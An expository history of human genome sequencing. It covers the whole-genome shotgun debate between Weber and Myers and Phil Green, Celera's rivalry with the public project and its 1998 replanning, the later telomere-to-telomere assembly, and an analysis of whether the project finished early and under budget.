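In 1982 Sanger's group sequenced the virus phage lambda, which has 48,502 letters, from random fragments. It remained the largest genome sequenced that way until 1995. Fraser, Eisen and Salzberg (2000), in *Microbial genome sequencing*, attribute the delay to software, because no program could join the many random reads from a larger genome into one sequence. In 1995 The Institute for Genomic Research, under Craig Venter, who later led Celera, used whole-genome shotgun to sequence the bacterium *Haemophilus influenzae*, whose genome has about 1.8 million letters, nearly forty times as many as phage lambda's. The institute used a program that its scientists had developed to assemble hundreds of thousands of short sequences copied from active genes. The method needed no ordered set of clones, which reduced the cost per finished letter.

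Two years later the geneticist James Weber and Gene Myers, who had not yet joined Celera, proposed the same method for human DNA in *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (Weber and Myers 1997). They wrote that Fred Blattner had suggested it about a decade before, without success. Under their plan, many laboratories would together produce 30 billion letters of raw sequence, or tenfold coverage, and one central group would assemble it. Half or more of the fragments would be 5,000 to 20,000 letters long, and the rest would be short enough for the reads from their two ends to overlap.

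Weber and Myers supported the plan with a computer simulation. They assumed reads of 400 letters, a minimum overlap of 35 letters, and a genome in which repeats made up 25 percent of the DNA and could never be used to join reads. About 16,000 gaps remained, averaging 70 letters. The random formula, with the same reads and overlap but no repeats, gives about 8,000 gaps. For an imaginary chromosome of 400 million letters, the mate pairs produced one scaffold from end to end in all 100 runs of the simulation. Weber and Myers estimated that 100 workstations could assemble the genome in 300 days, with the mapped landmarks as starting points. The assembly software did not exist yet, but they expected to write it in several person-years.

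Phil Green, a co-author of the quality-scoring program Phred, replied in the same issue with *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (Green, 1997). He pointed out that Weber and Myers had scattered reads at random along an imaginary genome and assumed, without assembling anything, that a program would correctly join overlapping reads except inside repeats. They had also spread the repeats evenly, while real ones often cluster. Some real duplications are tens or hundreds of thousands of letters long, and some recent ones are more than 99.9 percent identical.

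Green also argued that repeat problems grow roughly with the square of the number of repeats in the DNA being assembled. Weber and Myers' own assumptions imply about 2 million copies of short repeats in the genome, which can form about 2 trillion pairs. A clone of 150,000 letters would hold about 100 copies, or 4,950 pairs, and the 20,000 clones that span the genome would hold about 100 million pairs in total. Sequencing clone by clone therefore cuts the number of pairs that could be confused by a factor of about 20,000. Green gave little weight to success with bacteria, because bacteria have very few repeats.

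Green expected finishing to be the hardest stage. A laboratory that sequences one clone at a time keeps the small fragments it has read and can go back to the right one for more data. Green considered this impractical for a whole-genome project, which would have to keep track of about 50 million fragments for years. Weber and Myers planned to fill the gaps with PCR on the whole genome, but inside a repeated region this would copy every version of the repeat at once. The project also wanted both strands read nearly everywhere. Tenfold coverage gives only fivefold coverage of each strand, which would leave some stretches read on one strand only. Green estimated that fixing these alone would require 450,000 PCR reactions, even if they all worked. Weber and Myers had counted 616,000 such stretches in their simulation.

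The two sides also disagreed about cost. Weber and Myers assumed a price of 30 cents per finished letter for the clone-by-clone method, which they called optimistic, and 1 cent per raw letter for the shotgun, which they called conservative. At those prices, the clone-by-clone method would cost about $900 million by the end of 2003. The shotgun would cost $300 million for its 30 billion raw letters, and a budget of $130 million a year would cover that in three years, leaving $90 million for software. But the $300 million would buy a sequence that still had gaps. The comparison also looks weaker under Green's breakdown of costs, which put the random reading, at six- to eightfold coverage, at 60 to 70 percent of the cost of a finished clone. If a finished letter costs 30 cents, then about 20 cents of that is raw sequence, or nearly 3 cents per raw letter. At that price the whole-genome shotgun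 costs more than $800 million before anyone fills the gaps, and most of the saving disappears.

Green concluded that the whole-genome method would cost more, perhaps twice as much. Mapping and preparing clones took less than 10 percent of the cost, so skipping these steps would save little, while going from sevenfold to tenfold coverage would raise the cost of the reads from 70 percent of the old total to 100 percent. Other figures within his ranges give a smaller increase. If the reads were 60 percent of the old total, starting from eightfold coverage, they would rise to 75 percent. His point about timing was stronger. A whole-genome project buys nearly all its raw sequence at the start, at the prices of the time, whereas a hierarchical project, which proceeds clone by clone, keeps buying as the machines improve. The improvements he expected included capillary machines, which did arrive.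 The hierarchical method eventually produced finished letters for under nine cents each, less than a third of the price Weber and Myers had thought optimistic.

The disagreement was mostly about when a mistake would be discovered. In a clone-by-clone project, people find bad data or a faulty strategy as soon as they try to finish the first clones. In a whole-genome project, Green wrote, nobody would learn how serious the problems were until assembly began, when it would be too late to change course. Weber and Myers thought the reads would be useful from the first day, even if the sequence was incomplete, and that gaps could be filled in later years. Green thought reads with no known position were nearly useless. The public project kept the hierarchical method, partly because maps were such a small part of the budget that skipping them would save little. The pilot projects had shown, though,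 that mapping could still delay the work.

### The fruit fly

By early 2000 nobody had used the method on anything much larger than a bacterium, and Strivens describes considerable scepticism that it would work on a fly or a human. That spring Celera and the Berkeley Drosophila Genome Project, an academic group, presented the sequence of the fruit fly, whose genome is somewhat larger than the worm's 100 million letters. Myers reported that the program had made mistakes in less than 0.5 percent of its automated assembly of repeats.

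This was evidence that software could handle millions of reads from an animal, but it was weaker evidence about human DNA. Repeats made up only about 3 percent of the part of the fly genome that the groups sequenced, according to Waterston and colleagues, compared with about 40 percent of human chromosome 21. The fly groups also had almost fifteenfold coverage, at which the random formula predicts about one gap in 100 million letters. The remaining gaps must therefore have come mainly from repeats and from DNA that bacteria would not copy, and more reads would not have closed them. The scientists who later finished the fly sequence used clones.

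### The human genome in 2001

In February 2001 Celera and the public project both published drafts of the human genome. Sulston recalls in his memoir, *The Common Thread* (2002), that Celera's paper opened by crediting the sequence to whole-genome shotgun. Celera's 27 million reads gave 5.1-fold coverage. Three years earlier Venter had forecast fewer than 5,000 contigs, assuming tenfold coverage. At about half that depth, 27 million randomly placed reads would leave about 165,000 gaps, even in a genome with no repeats.

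Celera supplemented its own reads with the freely available public data. It took the contigs that the public laboratories had assembled from each clone, rather than their original reads, and cut them into artificial reads of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by exactly half. Celera said it did this to break up any mistakes in the public assembly. It then produced two versions of the genome. For one, its program assembled all the real and artificial reads together. For the other, Celera first sorted its reads by matching them to the public clones, then assembled each of 3,845 regions separately. Waterston and colleagues considered the second version hierarchical sequencing under another name. Celera based all the biological findings in its paper on that version.

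Waterston and colleagues objected that the artificial reads preserved information from the public assembly. Reads cut at regular intervals from a contig cover it without the gaps that random reads leave, so a program can put the contig back together. To test this, they cut the finished sequence of chromosome 22 into evenly spaced reads at twofold coverage, reassembled it, and compared the result with an assembly of random reads from the same chromosome.

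Celera's scientists repeated the experiment with their own program and argued that finished sequence was a poor stand-in for the data they had used. When they took the public data in September 2000, only 20 percent of it was finished. Most of it consisted of unordered contigs of 6,000 to 8,000 letters, with error rates of up to 4 percent near the ends. A program has to tolerate such errors, and this makes it confuse more repeats.

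| What went into the program | Tested by | Half of the letters lie in contigs of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 22, random reads, twofold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | about 2,000 letters or less |
| Chromosome 22, random reads, fivefold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | 11,000 letters |
| Chromosome 22, evenly spaced reads, twofold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | 421,000 letters |
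| The same, counting only perfect overlaps | Myers and colleagues | 2,488,500 letters |
| The same, allowing overlaps with 94 percent agreement | Myers and colleagues | 256,000 letters |
| Chromosome 22 among evenly spaced reads from all the public data | Myers and colleagues | 20,400 letters |
| Evenly spaced reads from all the public data | Myers and colleagues | 6,800 letters |

The last test is the closest to what Celera did, and it supports neither side fully. Celera's program turned the 677,708 public contigs into 2,081,677 smaller ones, so the cutting destroyed part of the public assembly. But half of the letters were still in contigs of at least 6,800 letters, about as long as the typical contig before the cutting, so much of the public laboratories' local work probably survived. The artificial reads could not supply the order of contigs over long distances, which Myers and colleagues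 attribute to Celera's mate pairs. Celera's fragments covered the genome 38.7 times, counting the full length of each fragment and not just the reads at its ends. Half of Celera's sequence lay in scaffolds longer than 3.56 million letters, while half of the public sequence lay in scaffolds shorter than 270,000.

Placing the scaffolds on the chromosomes was a separate difficulty. Celera's all-together version had nearly 119,000 scaffolds. Those longer than 30,000 letters were few enough to place using the public project's maps, but they contained only about 80 percent of the euchromatin, the part of the genome that includes most genes and that laboratories can readily clone. Maynard Olson had predicted more than 100,000 separate pieces, far too many to place. His prediction of the number of pieces was much closer than Venter's, though Celera sequenced the genome to much less depth than Venter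 had assumed.

Waterston and colleagues correctly objected that Celera had published no assembly of its own reads alone, so its paper could not show whether the method had worked. They did not claim that whole-genome shotgun could not work on a mammal, and they expected it to become useful for drafts. In *The independence of our genome assemblies* (2003), Adams, Sutton and colleagues still maintained that the public contribution to the structure and content of their sequence was minimal. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own test, at least for distances of a few thousand letters.

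*Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) gave a better answer a year later. Celera's scientists had improved their program and used it to assemble the mouse genome from 26 million of their own reads. The result was better than their human assemblies, so they reassembled the human reads, this time without the public contigs. They added only the sequences at the ends of BAC clones, which act as mate pairs over very long distances. The paper compares the new assembly with the public project's 2003 sequence. The two agreed on the order and orientation of 97 percent of the sequence, and most of the rest consisted of scaffolds in the wrong place. The new assembly filled some gaps in the public sequence, but the public sequence did better on exact and nearly exact repeats. Waterston told The Scientist that it would have been good to have this information three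 years earlier, and that the assembly still had many holes.

So the program could put most of a human genome in order without a clone map, which Green had thought very unlikely. Green was right about the repeats, though. Also in 2004, Evan Eichler and his colleagues compared the Celera and public sequences and found that whole-genome shotgun did very well on about 95 percent of the euchromatin. The method failed on duplications longer than 20,000 letters whose copies were more than 98 percent identical, as Holding reported in *Refining the genome*. Nobody in those years tried to finish a human sequence from whole-genome reads alone, so Green's forecast about the cost of finishing was never directly tested.

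### What later projects used

The public laboratories themselves turned to whole-genome reads for the mouse. They collected sixfold coverage, and by late 2001 an improved program had assembled half of the sequence into scaffolds longer than a million letters. The contigs were still short, with half of the sequence in contigs of 16,000 letters or less. The laboratories placed the contigs by matching them to the ends of BAC clones they had already mapped, and used the same clones to finish the sequence. At the end of 2002, Powledge reported in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that the mouse draft was better than the first draft of the human genome and that the method had become conventional.

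Some projects kept using the map-based method. *Development in Rice Genome Research Based on Accurate Genome Sequence* reports that the International Rice Genome Sequencing Project mapped clones over more than 95 percent of the rice genome and chose 3,453 of them for sequencing. By 2008, however, most published draft genomes had come from whole-genome shotgun or a hybrid of the two methods. The saving on clones and maps was worthwhile for a draft, but projects that wanted a finished sequence generally still needed the clones.

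## Celera's challenge and the new plan of 1998

Celera's founders announced in May 1998 that they would sequence most of the human genome by 2001. The public project was then aiming for a finished sequence in 2005. By March 1999 its leaders had promised a draft for the spring of 2000 and a finished sequence for 2003, and many people concluded that competition from Celera had caused the change. If they were right, the acceleration would be weak evidence of what better methods can do, in genomics or in other fields.

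### The proposal of 1994

In September 1994 Robert Waterston sent John Sulston an e-mail headed "an indecent proposal". Waterston's laboratory in St. Louis and Sulston's Sanger Centre in England were sequencing the worm genome together. Sulston gives the main figures in his memoir. Each laboratory was producing at most 10 million letters a year, and Waterston wanted each to reach 200 million. With a third laboratory doing the same, they would cover the human genome in five years, starting in 1996. He put the cost at $20 million a year for each laboratory, or about 10 cents a letter, which comes to $300 million for the whole genome.

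Waterston could offer this price because he proposed to put off most of the finishing. Software would assemble most of the sequence to 99.9 percent accuracy, and people would go on finishing about 10 million letters a year to 99.99 percent. Sulston and Waterston had already released unfinished worm sequence and found that biologists were glad to have it. They also had Phrap, an assembly program by Phil Green that handled human repeats much better than earlier programs. The plan relied on flat gels, so they did not need a new kind of sequencing machine.

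Waterston presented the plan to the heads of the genome laboratories that December. According to Sulston, nobody seriously challenged the arithmetic, but people raised other objections. There were too few mapped clones to supply such an operation, as Waterston knew. Some feared that everyone would lose interest in finishing the sequence once a draft existed. About 20 American laboratories stood to lose if the money went to a few large centres. Eric Lander, who ran the genome centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, thought the laboratories should first spend a couple of years automating their work, until they could increase output twentyfold.

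Sulston asked his British funders for £147.2 million over seven years to finish a third of the genome. In 1995 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, gave him about £60 million, enough for a sixth. Mike Dexter, who chaired the review and later directed the Trust, defended the decision by saying the work would be better and cheaper in two or three years. Sulston replied that the early years would cost little anyway, because the laboratories would still be mapping and building up, and would then be ready for better machines.

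### The pilot projects

NIH also held back, and paid for three-year pilot projects that began in 1996. Applicants had to sequence regions of a million letters or more and address clone supply, sequence quality and cost, and how to scale up. Investigators set numerical goals for each year. NIH staff then found that laboratories counted completed sequence differently, so they introduced a standard report. They also had the centres check the accuracy of one another's work.

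By the end of the second year the pilots had deposited 22.8 million finished letters in GenBank, the public database. That is less than 1 percent of the genome, though *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* (Guyer and colleagues) puts it at about 5 percent. The 5 percent figure is closer to the worldwide total, which *New Goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins, Patrinos, Jordan and colleagues, 1998) put at 180 million letters, or 6 percent, in October 1998. The world's laboratories could then finish about 90 million letters a year, and at that rate the rest of the genome would have taken 31 years.

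Large centres were paying an average of 50 cents per finished letter in 1998, the same figure that Collins and Fink had reported in 1995. The best centres were already below it, according to Sulston. The average fell steeply only after the years in which Dexter had expected waiting to be worthwhile.

NIH was preparing to expand sequencing before Celera was publicly known. Its staff planned to move more money into sequencing by 1999, when the pilots ended, and in January 1998 they published a call for applications to scale up.

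### Celera's plan

News of the company that became Celera broke on 8 May 1998, before it had a name. Perkin-Elmer, which owned the machine manufacturer ABI, was investing at least $300 million, and Craig Venter was to run the company. It would have 230 of ABI's new capillary machines, each handling 96 samples at once, and aimed to read 100 million letters a day. At 500 letters per read, each machine would have to run about nine batches a day. At that rate, the company could collect tenfold coverage of the genome in 300 days.

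Reporters repeated Venter's suggestion that this would cost a tenth of the public project's $3 billion, and Perkin-Elmer promised a "substantially complete" genome four years before the public project's target date. Sulston objects to both comparisons. The $3 billion was the budget for the whole research programme, not just for human sequencing. The public project aimed for a finished sequence, whereas Venter told the heads of the public centres that he would not close the gaps that needed work by hand. Venter also said that he could lower the price of sequencing a letter from 50 cents to 10. Waterston had given the same 10-cent figure in 1994, also for mostly unfinished sequence.

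The company promised to release its data every three months and to seek patents on only 200 to 300 genes. The heads of the public laboratories doubted it would keep to this, because a company that gave away its sequence would have little to sell. Their own rule, agreed at a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, was much stricter and required them to release assembled stretches of more than 1,000 to 2,000 letters within 24 hours. Maxson Jones and colleagues trace this practice to the worm researchers, who shared data early to check its quality and coordinate their work. In the human project, the rule also served to keep gene patents from impeding research. Daily release therefore predated Celera, although the company's arrival made people care about it more.

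Venter suggested that the public project leave the human genome to him and sequence the mouse. Its leaders feared that Congress would agree and cut their funding. At a hearing in June, Maynard Olson told a House subcommittee that "what we have is a press release" and no data. The testimony that day does not seem to have persuaded the members to stop funding the public project.

### The summer test and the October plan

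The public project got its first new money within days. Sulston had spent months preparing an application to raise the Sanger Centre's share from a sixth of the genome to a third, and he was due to present it to the Wellcome Trust's governors on 13 May. Michael Morgan, who handled the project for the Trust, worried that the governors would see no point in paying for work that a company was about to do. But Sulston argued that the sequence might otherwise end up in private hands, and the governors doubled the funding.

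At the end of May about 200 scientists and officials met in Virginia to discuss the project's next five-year plan. NIH staff had written a draft, but many attendees found serious fault with it, and the meeting rewrote it. Most agreed to read mapped clones from the whole genome quickly, at perhaps threefold coverage instead of the usual sixfold, while also increasing the output of finished sequence. Green and Richard Durbin, who ran computing at the Sanger Centre, dissented. Staff at several laboratories disliked separating the reading of a clone from its finishing.

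That summer each public centre picked a region of the genome, sequenced it by both strategies and compared the results. According to Guyer and colleagues, the investigators agreed that they could go much faster by expanding raw sequencing, but that this would produce only a draft. Biologists who tried the draft data found them fairly useful, though less so than the finished sequence they had been promised. Almost all the participants thought an early draft was worthwhile if the project remained committed to finishing the sequence.

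The test could show what biologists would lose by working from a draft. It was much weaker evidence about Celera's method, because a single region contains few of the repeats Green had warned about.

NIH and DOE published the new plan on 23 October 1998. It called for the international project to finish a third of the genome by the end of 2001 and to have a "working draft" of most of the rest, with the two together covering at least 90 percent of the genome at an accuracy of at least 99 percent. The project would finish the whole genome by the end of 2003. The accuracy required of the draft was lower than the 99.9 percent Waterston had proposed in 1994.

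Collins, Patrinos and colleagues called the schedule "audacious" and estimated that sequencing capacity would have to grow two- to threefold. That would be roughly enough for the third of the genome that was to be finished, which required about 270 million letters a year. But their target for 2003 was 500 million finished letters a year, more than five times the existing capacity.

### What changed in the public project

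The biggest change was in the order of work. The Sanger Centre and the St. Louis laboratory had read and finished clones at the same pace. Under the new plan, the centres moved ahead with reading and left much of the finishing for later. This gave biologists most of the genome sooner but did not reduce the amount of finishing left to do.

The new order made the shortage of mapped clones worse. In the autumn of 1998 Lander argued that laboratories should take clones at random, compare the first 100 reads from each with a central database, and drop any clone that another laboratory had already covered. Sulston and Waterston objected that this would disrupt their ordered sets of clones, encourage laboratories to pick out the valuable genes, and leave nobody responsible for finishing. In December they agreed that Waterston and Sulston would supply mapped clones, and that Lander could choose clones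 at random if the supply fell behind. Waterston's laboratory eventually kept a central map for the whole project.

NIH also concentrated its money. Its advisory council supported a scale-up at three large centres, in St. Louis, at the Whitehead Institute and at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston. The awards were cooperative agreements, which give agency staff a larger part in running the work than ordinary grants do. Each centre had numerical targets for the year, and the staff could change its funding if it missed them or far exceeded them. The staff counted only data that the centre had put in the public databases, so the 24-hour rule of 1996 now affected a centre's funding.

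In February 1999, at a meeting in Houston, Collins proposed to bring the draft forward by 18 months, to the spring of 2000. At the time, less than 15 percent of the genome had been sequenced, and the plan needed a tenfold increase in output within months. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003), who led the project at NIH, the Wellcome Trust and DOE, recall in *The Human Genome Project: Lessons from Large-Scale Biology* that attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed.

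The new capillary machines worked poorly at first, but by January 2000 the 20 public centres were together reading 1,000 letters a second around the clock, or about 86 million a day, close to the rate Celera had planned. NHGRI dates the main work on the draft to the 15 months from April 1999 to June 2000 and puts its cost at about $300 million worldwide. Waterston's 1994 estimate also comes to about $300 million, for a draft that Sulston considers better than the one the project produced.

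On 26 June 2000 the project announced that it had clones covering 97 percent of the genome, had sequenced 87 percent and had finished 24 percent, according to The Scientist's *Public or private?*. Asked why the project had not waited until the work was complete, Dexter replied that "we always said there'd be a draft by 2000", though the project had made that promise only 16 months earlier.

### Whether competition caused the speed-up

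| Timetable | Draft | Finished sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan, 1990 | none | 2005 |
| Waterston's proposal, September 1994 | end of 2000 | later, with no date |
| Celera, May 1998 | 2001 | not planned |
| Public plan, October 1998 | end of 2001 | end of 2003 |
| Public plan, as revised in early 1999 | spring 2000 | 2003 |
| What the public project achieved | June 2000 | April 2003 |

The evidence that Celera mattered is strongest for the draft. In 1995 the genome laboratories had declined to organise the project around a draft, but they adopted that plan within five months of the company's announcement. In May 1998 many people at the Sanger Centre and in St. Louis still wanted to sequence and finish in step. Sulston writes that Venter's appearance forced the project to look for a strategy that would get visible results quickly. NIH staff had to rewrite their call for applications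 to fit the draft. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos also name Celera among the reasons for the decision in Houston, and the gamble on a tenfold increase is hard to explain otherwise. NHGRI's sequencing budget also had its largest increase between 1998 and 1999.

The Scientist's *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003* described the October plan as the public leaders' response to Celera, which they had insisted was no challenge. According to Progress Educational Trust's *human genome project ahead of schedule*, when the leaders moved the draft forward again, they credited the efficiency and accuracy of the pilot projects, while some researchers credited the race. Collins told Russo, in *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'*, that the pilots had shown economies of scale.

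However, much of the expansion was under way before May 1998. Sequencing budgets had roughly tripled since 1996. NIH had already called for applications to scale up, and Sulston had prepared his. The old five-year plan ran out in 1998, and the agencies had been working on its successor for about a year. The project had also regularly beaten its targets without a rival. The 1993 plan called for 80 million finished letters from all species by 1998, and the laboratories produced 291 million.

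ABI's capillary sequencer made Celera possible, and the public centres bought it too. Sulston says that they had always intended to buy it, and that their earlier purchases had helped ABI develop it. The faster machine would therefore have led to both a private challenger and a quicker public project, even if neither had influenced the other.

Guyer and colleagues, two of whom worked at NIH during the project, call the competition "perceived" and largely the work of the media. This is hard to accept in full, because they also write that the company's plans caught the project off guard and led to the summer test and the new call for applications. Officials had reason to play down a company's influence on public policy, and Sulston had reason to stress that he and Waterston had been ready in 1994.

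A rough calculation suggests that the finished sequence could have arrived by 2003 without a race. Suppose the laboratories had 180 million finished letters at the end of 1998, were finishing 90 million a year, and then doubled that rate every year. They would finish 180 million letters in 1999, 360 million in 2000, 720 million in 2001 and 1.44 billion in 2002, bringing the total to 2.88 billion. The project's final sequence had 2.85 billion, and its capacity was above 1.4 billion letters a year by November 2002. The calculation gives 540 million letters, or 18 percent of the genome, by mid-2000, when the real figure was between 20 and 24 percent. So the actual rate of finishing roughly doubled each year, an increase the leaders thought attainable.

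The calculation doesn't show that the money for four successive doublings would have come without Celera. It also cannot explain the draft, which covered far more of the genome in June 2000 than the centres had finished. Competition probably brought the draft into the plan and moved it forward by a year or more, but it may have had little effect on the date of the finished sequence.

Records from before 8 May 1998 would help to settle the question. If the January 1998 call for applications offered about as much money for about as much output as the 1999 awards, then Celera mainly changed the order of the work. Early drafts of the five-year plan would show whether 2003 was already the target, and the agencies' budget requests for 1999 would show how much they had planned to spend before Celera appeared. If the centres ordered capillary machines before May, they were about to speed up anyway.

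## Whether the project finished early and below budget

On 14 April 2003 the public laboratories announced that they had completed the Human Genome Project. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) reports that officials initially told Congress to expect a cost of about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and completion by the end of 2005. By NHGRI's count, the project finished two and a half years early and spent $2.7 billion. The claim about time is true of the part of the genome that the laboratories set out to finish, but whether the project came in below budget depends on whose accounts one uses.

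### What the laboratories had completed

The finished sequence had 2.85 billion letters. NHGRI said in 2003 that it covered 99 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, and later, in a fact sheet on the project, that it covered 92 percent of the whole genome. Both figures are right, because the gene-containing part, or euchromatin, has about 2.88 billion letters and the whole genome has about 3.08 billion.

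The announcement reported fewer than 400 gaps, down from about 150,000 in the draft of June 2000. The version published the next year had 341. According to *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence* (Cole, McCann and colleagues, 2008), 308 of these were in the euchromatin and covered about 28 million letters in total. The other 33 were in the heterochromatin, the tightly packed and highly repetitive DNA found mainly around the middles of chromosomes, and covered roughly 200 million letters, or about 6 million each. The number of gaps is a poor guide to how much was missing, because a tenth of the gaps accounted for most of the missing DNA.

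NHGRI judged the result against a goal of finishing 95 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome to 99.99 percent accuracy. Its list of goals also includes a capacity of 500 million letters a year, which the project set in 1998, when the laboratories already knew a good deal about what they could do. For the genetic map, NHGRI lists a goal of one marker every 2 to 5 centimorgans, while Guyer and colleagues put it at one per centimorgan, and the project met both versions.

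The project's accuracy standard became stricter after it was planned. The planners of 1988 were ready to accept one error in a thousand letters, and NHGRI estimates that the finished sequence has fewer than one in 100,000. Bruce Alberts, who chaired the 1988 committee, said in 2003 that its members had not been sure even the lower standard was possible, and had doubted that anyone could produce unbroken sequence over millions of letters. In the finished version the average letter sits in an unbroken stretch of 27 million letters, compared with 81,900 in the draft.

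### Why the rest was out of reach

Each chromosome has a centromere, which the cell uses to pull the chromosome's two copies apart when it divides. Much of the centromere consists of one short unit repeated for millions of letters, so a 500-letter read from it fits equally well in thousands of places. Sequencing one clone at a time does not help, because the whole clone lies inside the repeat. Bacteria also tend to lose or rearrange this DNA, so researchers never obtained many of the clones they needed.

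The choice of donors also made gaps harder to close. The reference sequence combines clones from several people, who differ in how many copies of a repeat they have and how the copies are arranged. If the clones on either side of a gap come from different people, there may be no real chromosome that joins them. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, say that this made several of the gaps impossible to close.

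Even the gaps in the euchromatin were slow to close. Chromosome 22, the first human chromosome the project finished, had 11 gaps in 1999. Cole and colleagues concentrated on seven of them. They searched their clone collections again for pieces that reached into the gaps, sequenced these, and searched again from the new ends. This added a lot of sequence but closed only one gap. They then used PCR to copy the missing DNA directly. PCR works better over short stretches, so they looked for sequence inside the gaps that they could start from. Some came from Celera's reads, and some from the chimpanzee genome, which is similar enough to suggest what the human sequence should be. This closed five more gaps. Two others were closed from clones, so eight of the 11 gaps were closed by 2008, nine years after the project called the chromosome finished.

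Cole and colleagues also corrected four places where the clone in the reference lacked DNA that other people have. These had not counted as gaps because the sequence was continuous there. NHGRI had acknowledged in 2003 that the project's industrial methods had gone as far as they could, and that closing the remaining gaps would take individual research projects and new technology.

### Long reads and the complete sequence

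In 2013 the reference sequence still had 151 million unknown letters, and its centromeres were computer models. New technology from two companies eventually supplied the missing sequence. Oxford Nanopore's machines can read more than 100,000 letters in one go, but the reads originally had error rates above 5 percent. Pacific Biosciences' "HiFi" method reads about 20,000 letters with an error rate of 0.1 percent, because the machine reads the same circular molecule several times and takes the consensus.

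Accuracy matters because copies of a repeat differ only slightly. If two copies differ at one letter in 500, they have 40 differences over 20,000 letters. A read of that length with 5 percent errors has 1,000 mistakes, which hide the differences, while a read with 0.1 percent errors has 20. Most HiFi mistakes are miscounts of how many times the same letter occurs in a row, so Nurk and colleagues shrank every such run to a single letter before comparing reads. They then corrected the remaining mistakes and joined reads only where the overlap was exact, whereas Celera's program had accepted 94 percent agreement.

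The overlaps form a network in which each stretch of unambiguous sequence connects to the stretches that could follow it. A chromosome is a path through this network that passes through each repeat as many times as the repeat occurs. Nurk and colleagues estimated the number of passes from the depth of coverage. Where several paths were still possible, they used the longer Nanopore reads to choose between them.

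They also chose DNA from a cell line grown from a hydatidiform mole, an abnormal pregnancy in which the mother's DNA is lost and the father's is doubled. The two copies of each chromosome are therefore almost identical, so any difference between two similar reads probably means the reads come from different copies of a repeat. In ordinary cells, it could equally be a difference between the mother's and father's chromosomes.

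The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, named after the ends of chromosomes, published its first complete human chromosome, the X, in 2020. *Telomere-to-telomere assembly of a complete human X chromosome* describes how the consortium closed the last 29 gaps, including a centromere of about 3.1 million letters. In March 2022 it published the whole genome except the Y chromosome, which the cell line lacks. That sequence has 3.055 billion letters and an estimated error rate of one in 10 million. *The complete sequence of a human Y chromosome* (2023) added the Y's 62.5 million letters, more than half of which had been missing from the reference.

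"Complete" needs a small qualification. Five chromosomes each carry a long row of copies of a 45,000-letter unit that the cell uses to make ribosomes, which build proteins. In three of the five rows, even the longest reads could not determine the order of the copies, so Nurk and colleagues arranged them artificially and described the result as a model. Finishing a genome is also not yet routine. *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics* describes a later project that used long reads to assemble the genomes of 65 people and completed 39 percent of the chromosomes from end to end.

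### What the United States spent

The Department of Energy has published its own and NIH's funding year by year in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Budget* table. The totals for 1990 to 2003 add up to $3.7 billion in dollars of the day. Including 1988 and 1989, before the official start, makes it $3.8 billion, the figure that Akst, in *Billion dollar babies of the human genome*, took from a study of the project's economic effects. (The entry for 2002 is $2.5 million less than the sum of its two parts, which makes no difference here.)

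NHGRI's $2.7 billion is in 1991 dollars, so inflation explains part of the difference, but not all of it. American consumer prices rose by about 35 percent between 1991 and 2003, and adjusting each year's total for them turns $3.7 billion into about $3.1 billion, slightly more than the forecast. Without fiscal 2003, which had more than five months left when the project ended, the adjusted total is about $2.8 billion. Prices would have had to rise by about 5 percent a year, twice the actual rate, to reduce the full table's total to $2.7 billion. NHGRI may have used a different price index or left out programmes that the Energy Department counted. The saving of $300 million is about as large as the uncertainty in the accounts.

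Even if NHGRI's figure of $2.7 billion is right, the project cost about $208 million a year over its 13 years, slightly more than the planned $200 million. The total was lower than planned because the project ended sooner. Funding continued after it ended, and 2003 had the highest funding in the table, at $437 million.

Neither figure includes spending by other countries. NIH paid for 50 to 60 percent of the draft, and the Energy Department and foreign funders, mainly the Wellcome Trust, paid for the rest. According to NHGRI's fact sheet, $3 billion is close to the accurate number, though precise accounting across the international funders was difficult. In dollars of the day, that estimate must be too low, because the United States alone spent more than $3 billion.

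### What the sequence cost

Most of this money paid for parts of the research programme other than sequencing human DNA. NHGRI estimates that finishing the $300 million draft sequence cost about $150 million more worldwide. Earlier sequencing of small regions added some tens of millions. The maps cost at least many tens of millions and probably hundreds of millions. NHGRI puts the total at $500 million to $1 billion. The lower end leaves almost nothing for the maps, so the true total is probably well above it.

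NHGRI also estimates that a second sequence of the same kind would have cost about $50 million in 2003. Dividing each total by 2.85 billion letters gives a price per letter.

| What the money pays for | Total | Cost per finished letter |
|---|---|---|
| Draft and finishing only | $450 million | 16 cents |
| First sequence, lower estimate | $500 million | 18 cents |
| First sequence, upper estimate | $1 billion | 35 cents |
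| Whole genome at the price reported for November 2002 | under $257 million | under 9 cents |
| A repeat in 2003 | $50 million | 1.8 cents |

The price of under nine cents is therefore what a letter cost at the end of the project, and the average letter cost at least twice as much. The estimate for a repeat is also under nine cents a letter, but it is only a fifth of that ceiling and may be too low. By October 2003 the raw reads for one genome cost $40 million at the centres' reported prices, which leaves only $10 million of the $50 million estimate for mapping, assembly and finishing. For 2006, NHGRI put a finished sequence at $20 million to $25 million and a draft at $14 million. Applying the same ratio to the $40 million for raw reads in 2003 would make the repeat cost between $57 million and $72 million, still less than three cents a letter.

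Even at the repeat price, sequencing a letter cost only 57 to 114 times less than in 1988. That is about two orders of magnitude, while Guyer and colleagues claim five. Francis Collins told Akst in 2011 that the cost of sequencing had dropped 15,000-fold, a little over four orders of magnitude, but that drop includes savings from several years of machines that did not exist in 2003.

### Early and below budget, by each definition

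| Definition | Expected | Actual | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent of the euchromatin, finished | end of 2005 | April 2003 | over two years early |
| Every chromosome except the Y | end of 2005 | March 2022 | 16 years late |
| Every chromosome | end of 2005 | 2023 | over 17 years late |
| US spending in 1991 dollars, NHGRI's figure | $3 billion | $2.7 billion | 10 percent under |
| US spending in 1991 dollars, from the yearly table | $3 billion | about $3.1 billion | slightly over |
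| The human sequence alone, worldwide | $3 billion to $6 billion at 1988 prices | $500 million to $1 billion | 3 to 12 times cheaper |

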